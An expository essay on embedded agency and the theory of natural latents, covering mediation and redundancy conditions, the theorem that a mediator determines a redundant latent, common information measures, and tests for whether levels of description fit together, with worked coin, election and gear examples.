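# Whether natural abstractions compose into a consistent hierarchy of description levels

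## Why an agent smaller than its world needs several levels of description

A level of description is a set of variables used to describe a system, with rules for predicting some of those variables from others. A biologist can describe the same cow as molecules, as cells, as one organism or as a member of a herd. Each higher level drops detail that the one below it keeps, and allows predictions that would be infeasible to compute from the level below. People move between such levels all the time. How an agent should do so in general, and what makes its levels fit together, are open problems in the theory of embedded agency. The theory of natural abstractions grew partly out of attempts to solve them.

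An embedded agent is part of the world it models and smaller than that world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect, with no screen or controller separating her from it. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, she can think about and change herself, and she is smaller than her world.

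Most formal theories of rational action describe an agent like Alexei. The purest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can produce, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

### Why an exact model does not fit

In 2018, Demski and Garrabrant published a web version of the same material, *Embedded World-Models*, through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both worked. It gives the shortest argument that Emmy cannot copy Alexei's method. The agent is part of the world, so an exact model of the world has to include an exact model of the agent. That model alone would be as big as the agent, which leaves no room in the agent to model anything else.

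This quick argument has exceptions. A world with enough symmetry might have a perfect description that is also very short. An agent might also know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but be unable to work out most of what follows from them. MIRI grants this second case, in which the agent has logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of what it already believes. So the safer claim is that an embedded agent cannot, in general, hold a model that is both exact and usable. That is enough to create a need for levels, because an agent that knows the equations for every particle in a cow but cannot solve them still needs the concept of a cow.

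Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the size limit in *The World Is Bigger!*. Their worlds resemble Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Such a grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of it can act as an agent, with inputs, outputs and an internal state. They prove that the size of the internal state limits the agent's capacity, so some sequences of inputs and outputs are beyond it. This holds for any finite agent, so building a bigger one does not remove the limit. The theorem does not establish which details the agent should give up.

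The same limit undermines the standard account of learning. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and shifts probability towards the ones that predicted its observations well. The strongest guarantees for this procedure assume realizability, meaning that the true world is among the hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a case where this assumption fails. Suppose that the environment of one AIXI contains a second AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable in a certain weak sense, but AIXI itself is not, so the true environment is not among the first AIXI's hypotheses.

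The agent still has one guarantee, which is that its predictions will do almost as well as those of any hypothesis it holds, with a shortfall that depends only on the weight it initially gave that hypothesis. But MIRI lists several things that can still go wrong, including bad estimates of latent variables. A latent variable is one that nobody observes directly but that is included in a model to explain how the observed variables are related. Tables, cells and societies are usually latent variables. An agent could therefore predict its observations fairly well and still have poor grounds for its higher-level concepts.

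### The multi-level problem

Since Emmy cannot track everything, she needs high-level models, which describe the world in terms of objects like tables and chairs and require far less information. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, gave the example of a water bottle in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The bottle contains something like a mole of particles, about 6 × 10²³, yet six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation. When his host objected that one also needs to know whether the lid is open, Wentworth allowed a few more numbers, perhaps a dozen in all.

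A single rough model of this kind causes an agent little difficulty, but having several does. Demski and Garrabrant list multi-level modelling among the field's major open problems, by which they mean how to have several models of the same world at different levels of description and move well between them. Their discussion is only a few paragraphs long and contains no formalism, so it is better read as a list of complaints about probability theory than as a theory of levels.

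An agent with no limits could hold one joint probability distribution over all the molecules, in effect a table with a probability for every combination of molecular states. The position of the bottle is a function of the positions of its molecules, so the agent could work out the probability of any statement about the bottle from this table. Its levels of description would agree automatically, because they would all be calculated from the same distribution.

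Emmy has no such table. In Demski and Garrabrant's picture, it is as though she had a collection of Bayes nets that describe the world at different levels of accuracy. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which, together with the probabilities for each dependence. Most of the time, Emmy has to use the less accurate nets because she lacks computing power. Probability theory relates the variables within each net, but it has no rule for relating the variables of one net to those of another when the two were not derived from a shared distribution.

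It also contains no rule for when to switch models. The six-number model of the bottle is good enough for carrying it across a room, but not for predicting whether a full bottle will crack in the freezer, which depends on how water expands and how much the plastic can stretch. Emmy has to decide whether the finer model is worth the effort before she has run it, and ordinary conditioning on evidence does not determine that choice.

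Finally, the models do not line up exactly, so she has to translate between them, and they may contradict each other. Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether a contradiction is a sign that one of the models needs revision or is harmless because a high-level model is only an approximation.

They also give a reason to care about the higher levels for their own sake, suggesting that everything humans value exists only in high-level models. One advantage of this is that a person who cares about her friends need not stop caring when physicists revise their account of quarks. But it also means that her values attach to objects that do not appear as such in the lowest-level description, so somebody has to translate between the levels.

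### Abstraction as a proposed answer

In 2019 Wentworth proposed that the problems of embedded agency mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. He used "abstraction" to mean throwing away information about a system while still being able to predict some aspects of it reliably. He presented the proposal as an intuition about where to work.

Wentworth's examples were mostly inexact. A few summary statistics of a gas, such as its average energy and particle count, are enough to predict its pressure very precisely. A chip designer treats both 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts as a logical zero, though noise in the wires occasionally produces the wrong output. Wentworth regarded the exact abstractions of mathematics and computer science as an unusual corner case, and he wanted a theory that could also handle inexact ones.

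He broke this aim into smaller questions, using "map" for the agent's model and "territory" for the world. Given a way of making maps, which questions can one answer reliably from the resulting map? How does one translate a question about the territory into a question about the map? Given a territory and a class of questions, which map leaves out the most information but is still enough to answer them? He also asked how to use several maps together consistently when they support different questions, which is the question on his list closest to the multi-level problem. For instance, a construction crew may need both a street map and a map of the water mains to decide where to dig.

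That example differs from the multi-level problem in that a street map and a water-main map each show things the other omits, so neither is a summary of the other. Molecules and cells are related differently, because the state of the molecules determines the state of the cells. A theory could handle the construction crew's case by lining up both maps on the same coordinates, without helping with the cow. Wentworth expected a theory of abstraction to cover both cases, but the proposal does not show how.

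It drew two objections that bear on levels. Demski doubted that self-reference could wait until the simpler theory was finished. A traffic map that sends every driver down the quiet road makes that road busy, and he suspected that cases like this might change what sort of thing a belief has to be. Wentworth replied that the simpler problem would be far easier to solve first, and that its solution would probably suggest the right approach to the harder one. Another reader recalled, without having the reference at hand, that in games with hidden information, finding a near-optimal simplification typically takes at least as much computation as nearly solving the full game. If something similar holds elsewhere, an embedded agent often cannot compute the best map, and a theory for such agents has to account for the computation needed to make one.

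The research that followed centres on the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that many different kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions of the physical world, and that these are mostly the ones humans use. He thinks these abstractions arise because only a little of the information about any part of the world stays relevant far away from it. Erik, Leon and Lawrence's critical review of the research, *Natural Abstractions*, summarises the core of the hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. This is mainly an empirical claim, and at the time of the interview Wentworth said that his mathematics did not yet explicitly address agents.

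### The basic notions of information theory

The mathematics of natural abstractions rests on a few ideas, which an example with two bent coins can illustrate. Coin A lands heads nine times in ten, and coin B lands heads one time in ten. Someone picks one at random, without showing which, and flips it twice.

A **random variable** is a quantity whose value is uncertain, with a probability for each value it could take. The results of the first and second flips, X₁ and X₂, are random variables, and so is the identity of the coin, Λ. An observer who sees the flips but not the coin would treat Λ as a latent variable. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) treats the unknown bias of a die the same way, with many rolls as the observed variables.

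**Entropy** is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

where the sum runs over the possible values x. Before anyone flips the coin, heads and tails are equally likely, because the observer has no idea which coin it is. The entropy of X₁ is therefore 1 bit. A roll of a fair die has more, about 2.58 bits. If the observer knew that the coin was A, the entropy of a flip would fall to about 0.47 bits, since A seldom does anything but land heads.

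The two flips carry information about each other. Suppose the first lands heads. The coin is now A with probability 0.9, so the probability of heads on the second flip rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The uncertainty that remains about X₂ once X₁ is known is the conditional entropy H(X₂|X₁), and here it is about 0.68 bits. **Mutual information** is the number of bits that one variable tells about another, which is the drop in entropy:

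I(X₁; X₂) = H(X₂) − H(X₂|X₁) ≈ 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits

Now let the observer see which coin it is. If it is A, the chance of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, whatever order one considers the flips in, and the result of the first flip no longer changes the odds for the second. The flips are then **conditionally independent** given the coin:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ)

Once the coin is known, the two flips have zero mutual information. The entire 0.32 bits came from their dependence on the same coin. In this sense, a latent variable can account for everything the observed variables have in common, and here that variable is a single bit, A or B. After seeing X₁ alone, however, the observer still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is.

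Wentworth and Lorell build on these notions to define natural latents, which are summary variables that one agent can be sure of translating into another agent's terms. Their theorems concern a latent over one fixed set of observed variables. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, the observed variables are the molecules in separate chunks of the gas, and the latent is the temperature.

An embedded agent needs many levels of description above the molecules. It would like to summarise the temperatures, pressures and winds over a region as a storm, and then go on from storms to a climate, without returning to the molecules each time. The theory might support this, with the summaries at one level serving as the observed variables for the next, so that the levels nest. Or it might yield only separate summaries, each valid for its own set of variables, with no guarantee that they fit together.

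## What a natural latent is and what has been proven about it

Two agents can make the same predictions about the world with models whose latent variables look nothing alike. Wentworth and Lorell take this problem from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and state it mathematically. They suppose an agent knows that another agent makes the same predictions as she does about certain observed variables, and that his latent accounts for everything those variables have in common. They then ask when she can be certain that her own latent is a function of his, whatever his is. They answer that she can be certain exactly when her latent is natural.

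### Mediation and redundancy

A natural latent has to satisfy two conditions, mediation and redundancy, relative to a fixed list of observed variables X₁, …, Xₙ. A latent Λ **mediates** between the observed variables if they are conditionally independent given Λ:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × … × P(xₙ | λ)

In the previous section's example, the identity of the bent coin mediates between the two flips. So does a copy of the first flip, because someone who already knows the first flip can learn nothing more about it from the second. A mediator can therefore contain any amount of irrelevant detail.

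Redundancy limits the detail. Λ is **redundant** if one can read it off from each observed variable alone, which means that there are functions f₁, …, fₙ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = … = fₙ(Xₙ)

A constant passes this test trivially, so redundancy alone does not make a useful summary either. A **natural latent** is both a mediator and redundant.

Hardly any variable of practical interest meets these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell assign each condition an error, measured in bits. The redundancy error is H(Λ|Xᵢ), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing Xᵢ. The mediation error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the true distribution is from the one that would hold if the observed variables were independent given Λ. For two observed variables, it equals I(X₁; X₂|Λ), the mutual information between them given Λ.

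Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, divided into chunks that each hold a great many molecules. Measuring any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the estimate is almost the same for every chunk, so the temperature is approximately redundant. It also approximately mediates, because molecular motion is chaotic and, once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no information about a distant one. They offer this as an intuitive example and do not calculate the errors.

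Whether the biased die's bias is a natural latent depends on the choice of observed variables. The rolls are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them. But a single roll reveals little about the bias, so the bias is not redundant over single rolls. If the first 500 rolls are one observed variable and the next 500 are another, either batch gives roughly the same estimate of the bias. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a forum post from 2024, adds that the latent has to be the bias "to reasonable precision", since no finite number of rolls fixes all its decimal places.

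In the bent-coin example, one flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin was flipped, while a batch of five leaves an average of about 0.04 bits. The identity of the coin is therefore a poor natural latent over two single flips and a fairly good one over two batches of five.

### The weaker redundancy condition of March 2025

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker form of redundancy. It requires only that one could drop any single observed variable without losing information about the latent:

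P(λ | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(λ | all the x's except xⱼ), for every j

A thousand single rolls of the die come close to satisfying this condition, since any 999 of them give almost the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000. Wentworth and Lorell still prefer the two batches of 500, because the error bounds they can prove get worse as the number of observed variables grows.

A small example shows the difference between the weak and strong forms. Let A, B and C be independent fair coin flips, and let three people each see two of them, so that X₁ = (A, B), X₂ = (B, C) and X₃ = (C, A). The latent (A, B, C) mediates between the three observations. It also passes the weak test, because any two of the people can together work out all three flips. It fails the strong test, because each person alone is missing one flip. Only a constant can be worked out from every observation separately, and a constant does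 not mediate between them, so these variables have a weak natural latent but no strong one.

The weak form also permits latents that the observed variables do not fully determine. For example, a natural latent with an unrelated coin flip attached still qualifies. Two such latents hold the same information about the observed variables but may differ in their noise, so the March version offered a weaker guarantee. An agent could be sure only that her latent was a "stochastic function" of the other agent's, meaning that his latent would give the right probabilities for hers. This guarantee also required the two latents to be independent given the observed variables. She could always meet that requirement by replacing her latent with a freshly sampled one that had the same statistical relation to the observed variables, but the guarantee then applied to the replacement.

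In the forum post accompanying the September 2025 version, Wentworth and Lorell called their earlier paper mediocre, mainly because of this caveat. The new version requires the strong form, which removes both the noise and the caveat. From here on, "redundancy" means the strong form.

### The main theorem

Suppose that M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and that R is redundant over them. The central theorem is that M determines R.

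The proof in the exact case starts from the fact that M mediates, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of M. R is a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, so R is independent of itself given that value. Only a constant is independent of itself, so each value of M allows just one value of R, which means that M determines R.

For the approximate case, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives a short proof with Bayes nets. Start with the diagram in which M mediates between X₁ and X₂. Attach a copy of R to X₁, at a cost of H(R|X₁) bits of error, and another copy to X₂, at a cost of H(R|X₂). Then ignore X₁ and X₂. What remains is a diagram in which M mediates between two copies of the same variable, and the error of such a diagram is H(R|M). The errors add up to

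H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

If both redundancy errors are at most ε, the error in the theorem's conclusion is at most the mediation error plus 2ε. Small violations of the conditions therefore lead only to small violations of the conclusion.

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and before flipping it she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1000 flips. The bias is M, the two batches are X₁ and X₂, and the median of the first batch is R.

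The bias mediates exactly, and the first batch determines its own median exactly. The only error comes from trying to guess the first median from the second batch. Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of heads in the two batches, and n = 1000. Every value of N₂ from 0 to n is equally likely, with probability 1/(n + 1), and

P(N₁ | N₂) = [n! / (N₁! (n − N₁)!)] × [(n + 1)! / (N₂! (n − N₂)!)] × [(N₁ + N₂)! (2n − N₁ − N₂)! / (2n + 1)!]

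The paper prints some of these factors on the wrong side of the fraction, but the script in its appendix has them right. Adding up the probabilities for N₁ below 500, and separately for the rest, gives the chance of each median. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, almost all of it from coins that are nearly fair. A batch of 1000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so about 6% of the possible coins are too close to fair for the batch to settle the median, and each of those contributes up to one bit.

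With ε = 0.058, the general form of the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The true value, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits, so the sharper bound is reasonably tight here. However, the median is not itself a natural latent, because two batches from a coin that mostly lands heads will still resemble each other in how many heads they contain, information that is not in the median.

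Three properties of natural latents follow from the theorem. A natural latent Λ is redundant, so every mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant latent, which makes it the largest redundant latent. If two latents are natural over the same variables, each determines the other, so they can differ only in how they label their values, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. In the approximate case, each has little entropy given the other.

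### Translation between agents

The guarantee about other agents follows from the first of these properties. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is natural, it is the smallest mediator, so Bob's latent determines it. Alice does not need to know anything else about Bob's model.

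Conversely, only a natural latent guarantees Alice that her latent will be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since a copy of X₁ mediates, or he could use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

The guarantee covers translation in only one direction. If Bob keeps track of every molecule in one chunk of the gas and Alice keeps only the temperature, he can work out her latent from his, but she cannot recover the details of the molecules from the temperature. Translation in both directions requires both latents to be natural.

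The theorem also guarantees that a translation exists without limiting how hard it is to find or compute. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents trying to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. They also suggest that many kinds of mind will use natural latents, because a system with little bandwidth benefits from keeping the smallest mediator, and a system that must not depend too heavily on any one input benefits from tracking what is redundant. These arguments are plausible but separate from the theorem, which does not predict what any learning system will represent.

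### When a natural latent exists

Many sets of variables have no natural latent. Two variables X₁ and X₂ have one exactly when there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with certainty, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given this shared value.

Information theorists studied the shared value decades earlier under the name **common part**. It is defined using a graph whose nodes are the possible values of X₁ and X₂, with a line between a value of X₁ and a value of X₂ whenever the two can occur together. The common part is the label of the connected piece that contains the actual pair of values. Either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to identify this piece. No redundant variable can be finer, because f₁ and f₂ must give the same result on any two values joined by a line, and therefore on all values in a connected piece.

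Péter Gács and János Körner introduced the entropy of the common part as a measure of common information in 1973. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) writes it as

C_GK(X₁, X₂) = max H(f(X₁)), over all f and g with f(X₁) = g(X₂) with probability 1

This is the size of the largest redundant latent. In 1975, Aaron Wyner introduced another measure, the least information about X₁ and X₂ that a mediator can carry. The mutual information always lies between the two measures. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) notes that either measure equals the mutual information if and only if the common part mediates. An exact natural latent therefore exists precisely when the largest redundant latent and the smallest mediator coincide.

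For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are 20-bit strings that always share their first ten bits, while the remaining bits are independent coin flips. The common part is the ten shared bits. The strings are independent given those bits, so the common part is a natural latent, and all three measures equal 10 bits.

Two fair bits that differ 10% of the time share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of mutual information, where 0.469 bits is the uncertainty about one bit after seeing the other. But all four combinations of values can occur, so the drawing has only one connected piece and the common part is a constant. The largest redundant latent therefore carries no information. A constant does not mediate between two bits that usually agree, so there is no exact natural latent.

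We can still look for an approximate natural latent. A constant latent leaves all 0.531 bits of mutual information between X₁ and X₂ unexplained. Using X₁ as the latent removes the mediation error, but someone who sees only X₂ is left with 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the latent. A third option is a hidden fair bit that X₁ and X₂ copy independently, each with a 5.3% chance of error. This reproduces the 10% disagreement rate, and the hidden bit mediates exactly.

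| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error from X₁ | Redundancy error from X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Hidden bit | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

The hidden bit is Wyner's smallest mediator. By the formula in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019), it carries 0.873 bits of information about the pair. By comparison, the mutual information between the two bits is 0.531 bits, and their common part has 0 bits.

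The exact condition is also sensitive to tiny changes in the distribution. The common part of the two bits is one full bit if they never differ, but zero if they differ even once in a billion cases. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) points out this discontinuity in the Gács–Körner measure. The error terms in the theory of natural latents change gradually instead. With a disagreement rate of 0.1%, a copy of X₁ has a redundancy error of only about 0.011 bits and would count as an excellent natural latent for most purposes.

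### Whether noisy latents imply exact ones

Wentworth and Lorell got a cleaner theorem by assuming that the observed variables determine the latent, but this assumption may exclude useful cases. They call latents that satisfy it deterministic, and latents of the older kind, which need not satisfy it, stochastic. For two variables, a stochastic latent has redundancy errors I(Λ; X₁|X₂) and I(Λ; X₂|X₁), which measure only how much information each observed variable adds about the latent once the other is known. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one.

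A reader of their work suggested an example of the difference. Whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples both depend on the temperature. Someone who has seen the mirror may learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, and still not know the temperature. Wentworth replied that the deterministic counterpart would probably be just whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs. Another reader noted that this works only if fog and goose pimples set in at about the same temperature.

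The open question was whether a good stochastic natural latent always implies a deterministic one that is nearly as good. It does when the errors are zero, because one can throw away the noise and keep the common part. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof of the approximate case. In August they published their own proof, titled *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

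The proof began by resampling, which means replacing the latent with a new one drawn from its distribution given only one of the observed variables. This makes one redundancy condition hold exactly, and their earlier result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, was supposed to show that the other error stays small. The proof then improved the latent until no error could be reduced without increasing another. They argued that merging the values of such a latent that give the same predictions leaves a deterministic latent.

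Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026) that they studied the proof hoping to improve its bounds, and found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples to show that the error from the faulty step could grow without bound. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the proof and withdrew it.

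Harwood and Gillen still believed the claim. In a numerical search, the largest ratio they found between the total error of the best deterministic latent and that of the best stochastic one was about 1.82. In the example of the two noisy bits, the hidden bit has a total stochastic error of 0.342 bits, while the best deterministic latent, a copy of either noisy bit, has a total error of 0.469 bits.

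They also observed that a constant or a copy of one variable can always serve as the latent, so the total deterministic error never has to exceed the smallest of I(X₁; X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). This falls well short of a proof, because all three quantities equal 10 bits for the 20-bit strings described above, even though an exact natural latent exists. A commenter raised this difficulty using strings of arbitrary length.

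The problem is no longer open. The withdrawn post now links to a new proof from August 2026, which has been verified in the proof-checking program Lean. It shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most a constant times that of the best stochastic latent. Contributors have since lowered the constant from 1771 to 96, but the bound is still too loose to be of much use. For example, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that some deterministic latent has an error of at most 0.96 bits. For two binary variables, copying one of them often gives a smaller error than that. The numerical results suggest that the bound holds with a far smaller constant.

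This doesn't affect the theorem that a mediator determines a redundant latent, because the theorem assumes strong redundancy and its proof doesn't use the withdrawn result.

### What the theorem takes as given

The guarantee of translation requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to the observed variables, although they may disagree about other parts of the world. Agents who have learned from different data will seldom agree exactly, and levels within a single agent may conflict in the same way. The guarantee also requires Bob's latent to mediate between X₁ and X₂. Any connection between them that his model leaves unexplained counts as a mediation error and weakens the guarantee accordingly.

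The most important assumption for a theory of levels is the grouping, the choice of how to divide the lower-level variables into X₁, X₂ and so on. The theorem does not supply a grouping. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on one, and usually picture its parts as separate in space or time.

Different groupings of the same data can have different natural latents. In the example of the three people who each see two of the coin flips A, B and C, there was no strong natural latent over the three separate observations. If the second and third people pool their observations, the grouping has two parts, (A, B) and all three flips, and the natural latent is (A, B). If the first and third people pool theirs instead, the natural latent is (B, C). Both latents are exact, but neither determines the other, so if two agents chose these different groupings, there is no guarantee that either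 could translate the other's latent. An agent that wants to stack latents into levels has to choose a grouping again at every level.

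## What it would mean for levels to fit together

People use "level" for at least three orderings. A fir is a tree and a tree is a plant, so "plant" is above "fir" in an ordering of kinds. Molecules make up cells and cells make up organisms, which is an ordering of parts and wholes. One can also describe a litre of water by the position of every molecule, or just by its temperature and volume. These describe the same water in different amounts of detail, which is an ordering of grain.

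Philosophers have tried to distinguish these orderings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018), Marjorie Grene distinguished in 1987 between the hierarchy of parts within an organism and the ranks of biological classification. Ordering by parts is easier to confuse with ordering by grain. In *Levels* (2019), Christian List repeats Jaegwon Kim's example of a marble slab, which is made up of smaller pieces but is not at a higher level than those pieces in any useful sense.

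A gear in a car's gearbox has a place in all three orderings. It is a helical gear, which is a kind of gear, which is a kind of machine component. It is also part of the gearbox, which is part of the car. And an engineer can describe it atom by atom or by its angle and speed alone. "Gear" and "gearbox" are both above this particular object, but neither is above the other, because some gears, such as those in a watch, are not part of a gearbox, and some parts of a gearbox, such as its bolts, are not gears. The result is a partial order rather than a single ladder, since some items can't be ranked against each other.

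In the theory of natural latents, the difference depends on which variables are grouped together. If the observed variables are this gear and gears from other machines, what they share is roughly the design of a gear. If they are the moving parts of one gearbox, what they share is how fast the engine is turning. If they are chunks of steel within the gear, what they share is the gear's angle. An agent that stacked latents without tracking the grouping could easily move from a part to a kind and back.

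### Five tests of fit

Fit is easiest to define for levels of grain, which all describe the same system. Let X be the system's full state, and let each higher level be a variable we can calculate from X. Two toy systems illustrate the tests.

One example is an election in which nine people, in three districts of three, vote for either Ada or Ben. The other is a gear with six teeth, numbered 0 to 5. Every second it turns by one tooth, so the number of the top tooth goes up by one, or from 5 back to 0. Starting from tooth 0, the teeth alternate between red and blue and carry the letters P, Q, R, P, Q, R.

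**Nesting** means that each higher-level variable is a function of the variables one level down. For a middle level Y and a higher level Z, the condition is

Z = g(Y) for some function g, or equivalently H(Z|Y) = 0

The number of votes for each candidate in each district determines the national totals, so the totals pass the test. If the middle level records only who won each district, the winner of the popular vote fails it. Ada could win two districts by two votes to one and lose the third by three votes to none, which gives her most of the districts but only four of the nine votes. If all nine people vote by flipping a fair coin, knowing the district winners reduces the uncertainty about who won the popular vote from 1 bit to an average of 0.44 bits. The individual votes always determine the popular winner, so dependence on the lowest level is not enough for nesting.

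**Route independence** means that different intermediate levels or groupings lead to the same higher-level variable. If f₁ and f₂ are two ways of summarising X, and g₁ and g₂ take those summaries to the level above, the condition is

g₁(f₁(X)) = g₂(f₂(X)) for every possible X

National totals pass the test because they are the same whether officials add up the votes by district or by voters' age. Who wins the most districts does not pass, because that can change with the boundaries. In the election above, Ada won two of the three districts. If officials redraw the boundaries so that two districts have one Ada voter each and the third has two, Ben wins two of the three, although nobody has changed their vote.

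**Closure** means that a level's present state predicts that level's future as well as the full lower-level state does. Writing Yₜ for the state of the level at time t, the condition is

I(Xₜ; Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) = 0

The colour of the top tooth passes, because red always follows blue and blue always follows red. A level that records only whether the top tooth is one of 0–2 or one of 3–5 fails, because predicting the next half requires knowing the exact tooth. If all the teeth are equally likely, the gear has a one-in-three chance of crossing from either half into the other at the next step, and knowing the exact tooth gives another 0.92 bits of information about which half comes next.

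**Intervention consistency** means that acting and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then performing the matching higher-level act. If f is the summary and a is an act on the full state, there has to be a higher-level act b such that

f(a(x)) = b(f(x)) for every state x

Turning the gear forward by one tooth has a matching act at the level of colour, which is to switch the colour. A lever that pushes the gear back from tooth 5 to tooth 4, and otherwise does nothing, has no matching act. Teeth 1 and 5 are both blue, but pulling the lever leaves the colour blue when tooth 1 is at the top and changes it to red when tooth 5 is at the top, so no rule that mentions only colours can describe what the lever does.

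**Agreement between agents** means that two agents who start from the same lowest-level variables arrive at interchangeable variables at every level. If Y and Y′ are their variables at some level, the condition for that level is

H(Y|Y′) = H(Y′|Y) = 0

If two agents have each found an exact natural latent over the same grouping, they pass at that level, because each latent determines the other. Two agents watching the gear fail if one records the colour of the top tooth and the other records its letter, because neither can infer anything about the other's variable from her own. Each of the six teeth has its own combination of colour and letter, so an agent who knows the colour still has three equally likely letters to choose from, which is 1.58 bits of uncertainty. An agent who knows the letter has 1 bit of uncertainty about the colour.

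As with natural latents, one can replace each exact condition with an error in bits. For nesting, the errors at worst add up on the way to the top:

H(Z|X) ≤ H(Y|X) + H(Z|Y)

Ten steps with an error of 0.1 bits each could therefore leave someone who knows the bottom level completely with up to 1 bit of uncertainty about the top level, which is the most a yes-or-no variable can have.

### How the tests depend on one another

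Route independence requires nesting, because on each route the intermediate level has to determine the higher one. Nesting is not sufficient, however. Under either set of district boundaries, the district winners determine who wins the most districts, but the overall winner differs between the two sets.

Nesting and closure are independent. The two halves of the gear nest above the exact tooth, because they are a function of it, but they are not closed. Colour and letter are both closed, but neither is a function of the other, so they would not nest if an agent placed colour above letter.

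Closure does not imply intervention consistency, since the colour is perfectly predictable until someone pulls the lever. Intervention consistency for a given set of acts does not imply closure either. Turning the gear by three teeth always swaps the two halves, so the halves satisfy intervention consistency for that act, even though they are not predictable from one second to the next. But if the set of acts includes letting the gear run for a second, intervention consistency does imply closure. A claim that two levels agree about interventions therefore means little unless it specifies which interventions.

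Colour and letter also show that agreement is separate from prediction. Two agents could each predict the future of their own level without error and still have no way to translate between the levels. They could also both use the halves and understand each other perfectly while predicting badly.

Agreement between agents is closest to route independence. If all agents must agree, whatever groupings they use, then all routes must lead to variables that differ only in their labels. Agreement between two agents is much weaker evidence, because they may have taken the same route.

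A hierarchy passes all five tests if every higher level is a constant or if every level is a complete copy of X, but neither kind is useful. The tests measure only whether levels cohere, so a theory of levels also needs conditions such as mediation and redundancy to specify what a summary must keep and what it may drop.

### Whether nature comes in levels

In 1958, Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. In their scheme, everything at one level consists entirely of things from the level below, and each level has its own science. They hoped to unify the sciences by explaining each level in terms of the one beneath it. Philosophers now call this the layer-cake picture, and few defend it.

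The world does not divide neatly into layers. Biologists class blood as a tissue, but it contains water and vitamins directly, not only as parts of cells. Potochnik and McGill (2012) point out that a blue whale and a yeast cell are both organisms, although the whale consists of organs and tissues and the yeast cell of parts such as a membrane, a nucleus and mitochondria. The bacteria in the whale's gut are both organisms and parts of an organism. The sciences do not match the layers either. In *Levels* (2015), the philosopher Carl Craver observes that cytologists, anatomists and electrophysiologists all study cells, while evolutionary biologists have to know about genes, organisms and populations.

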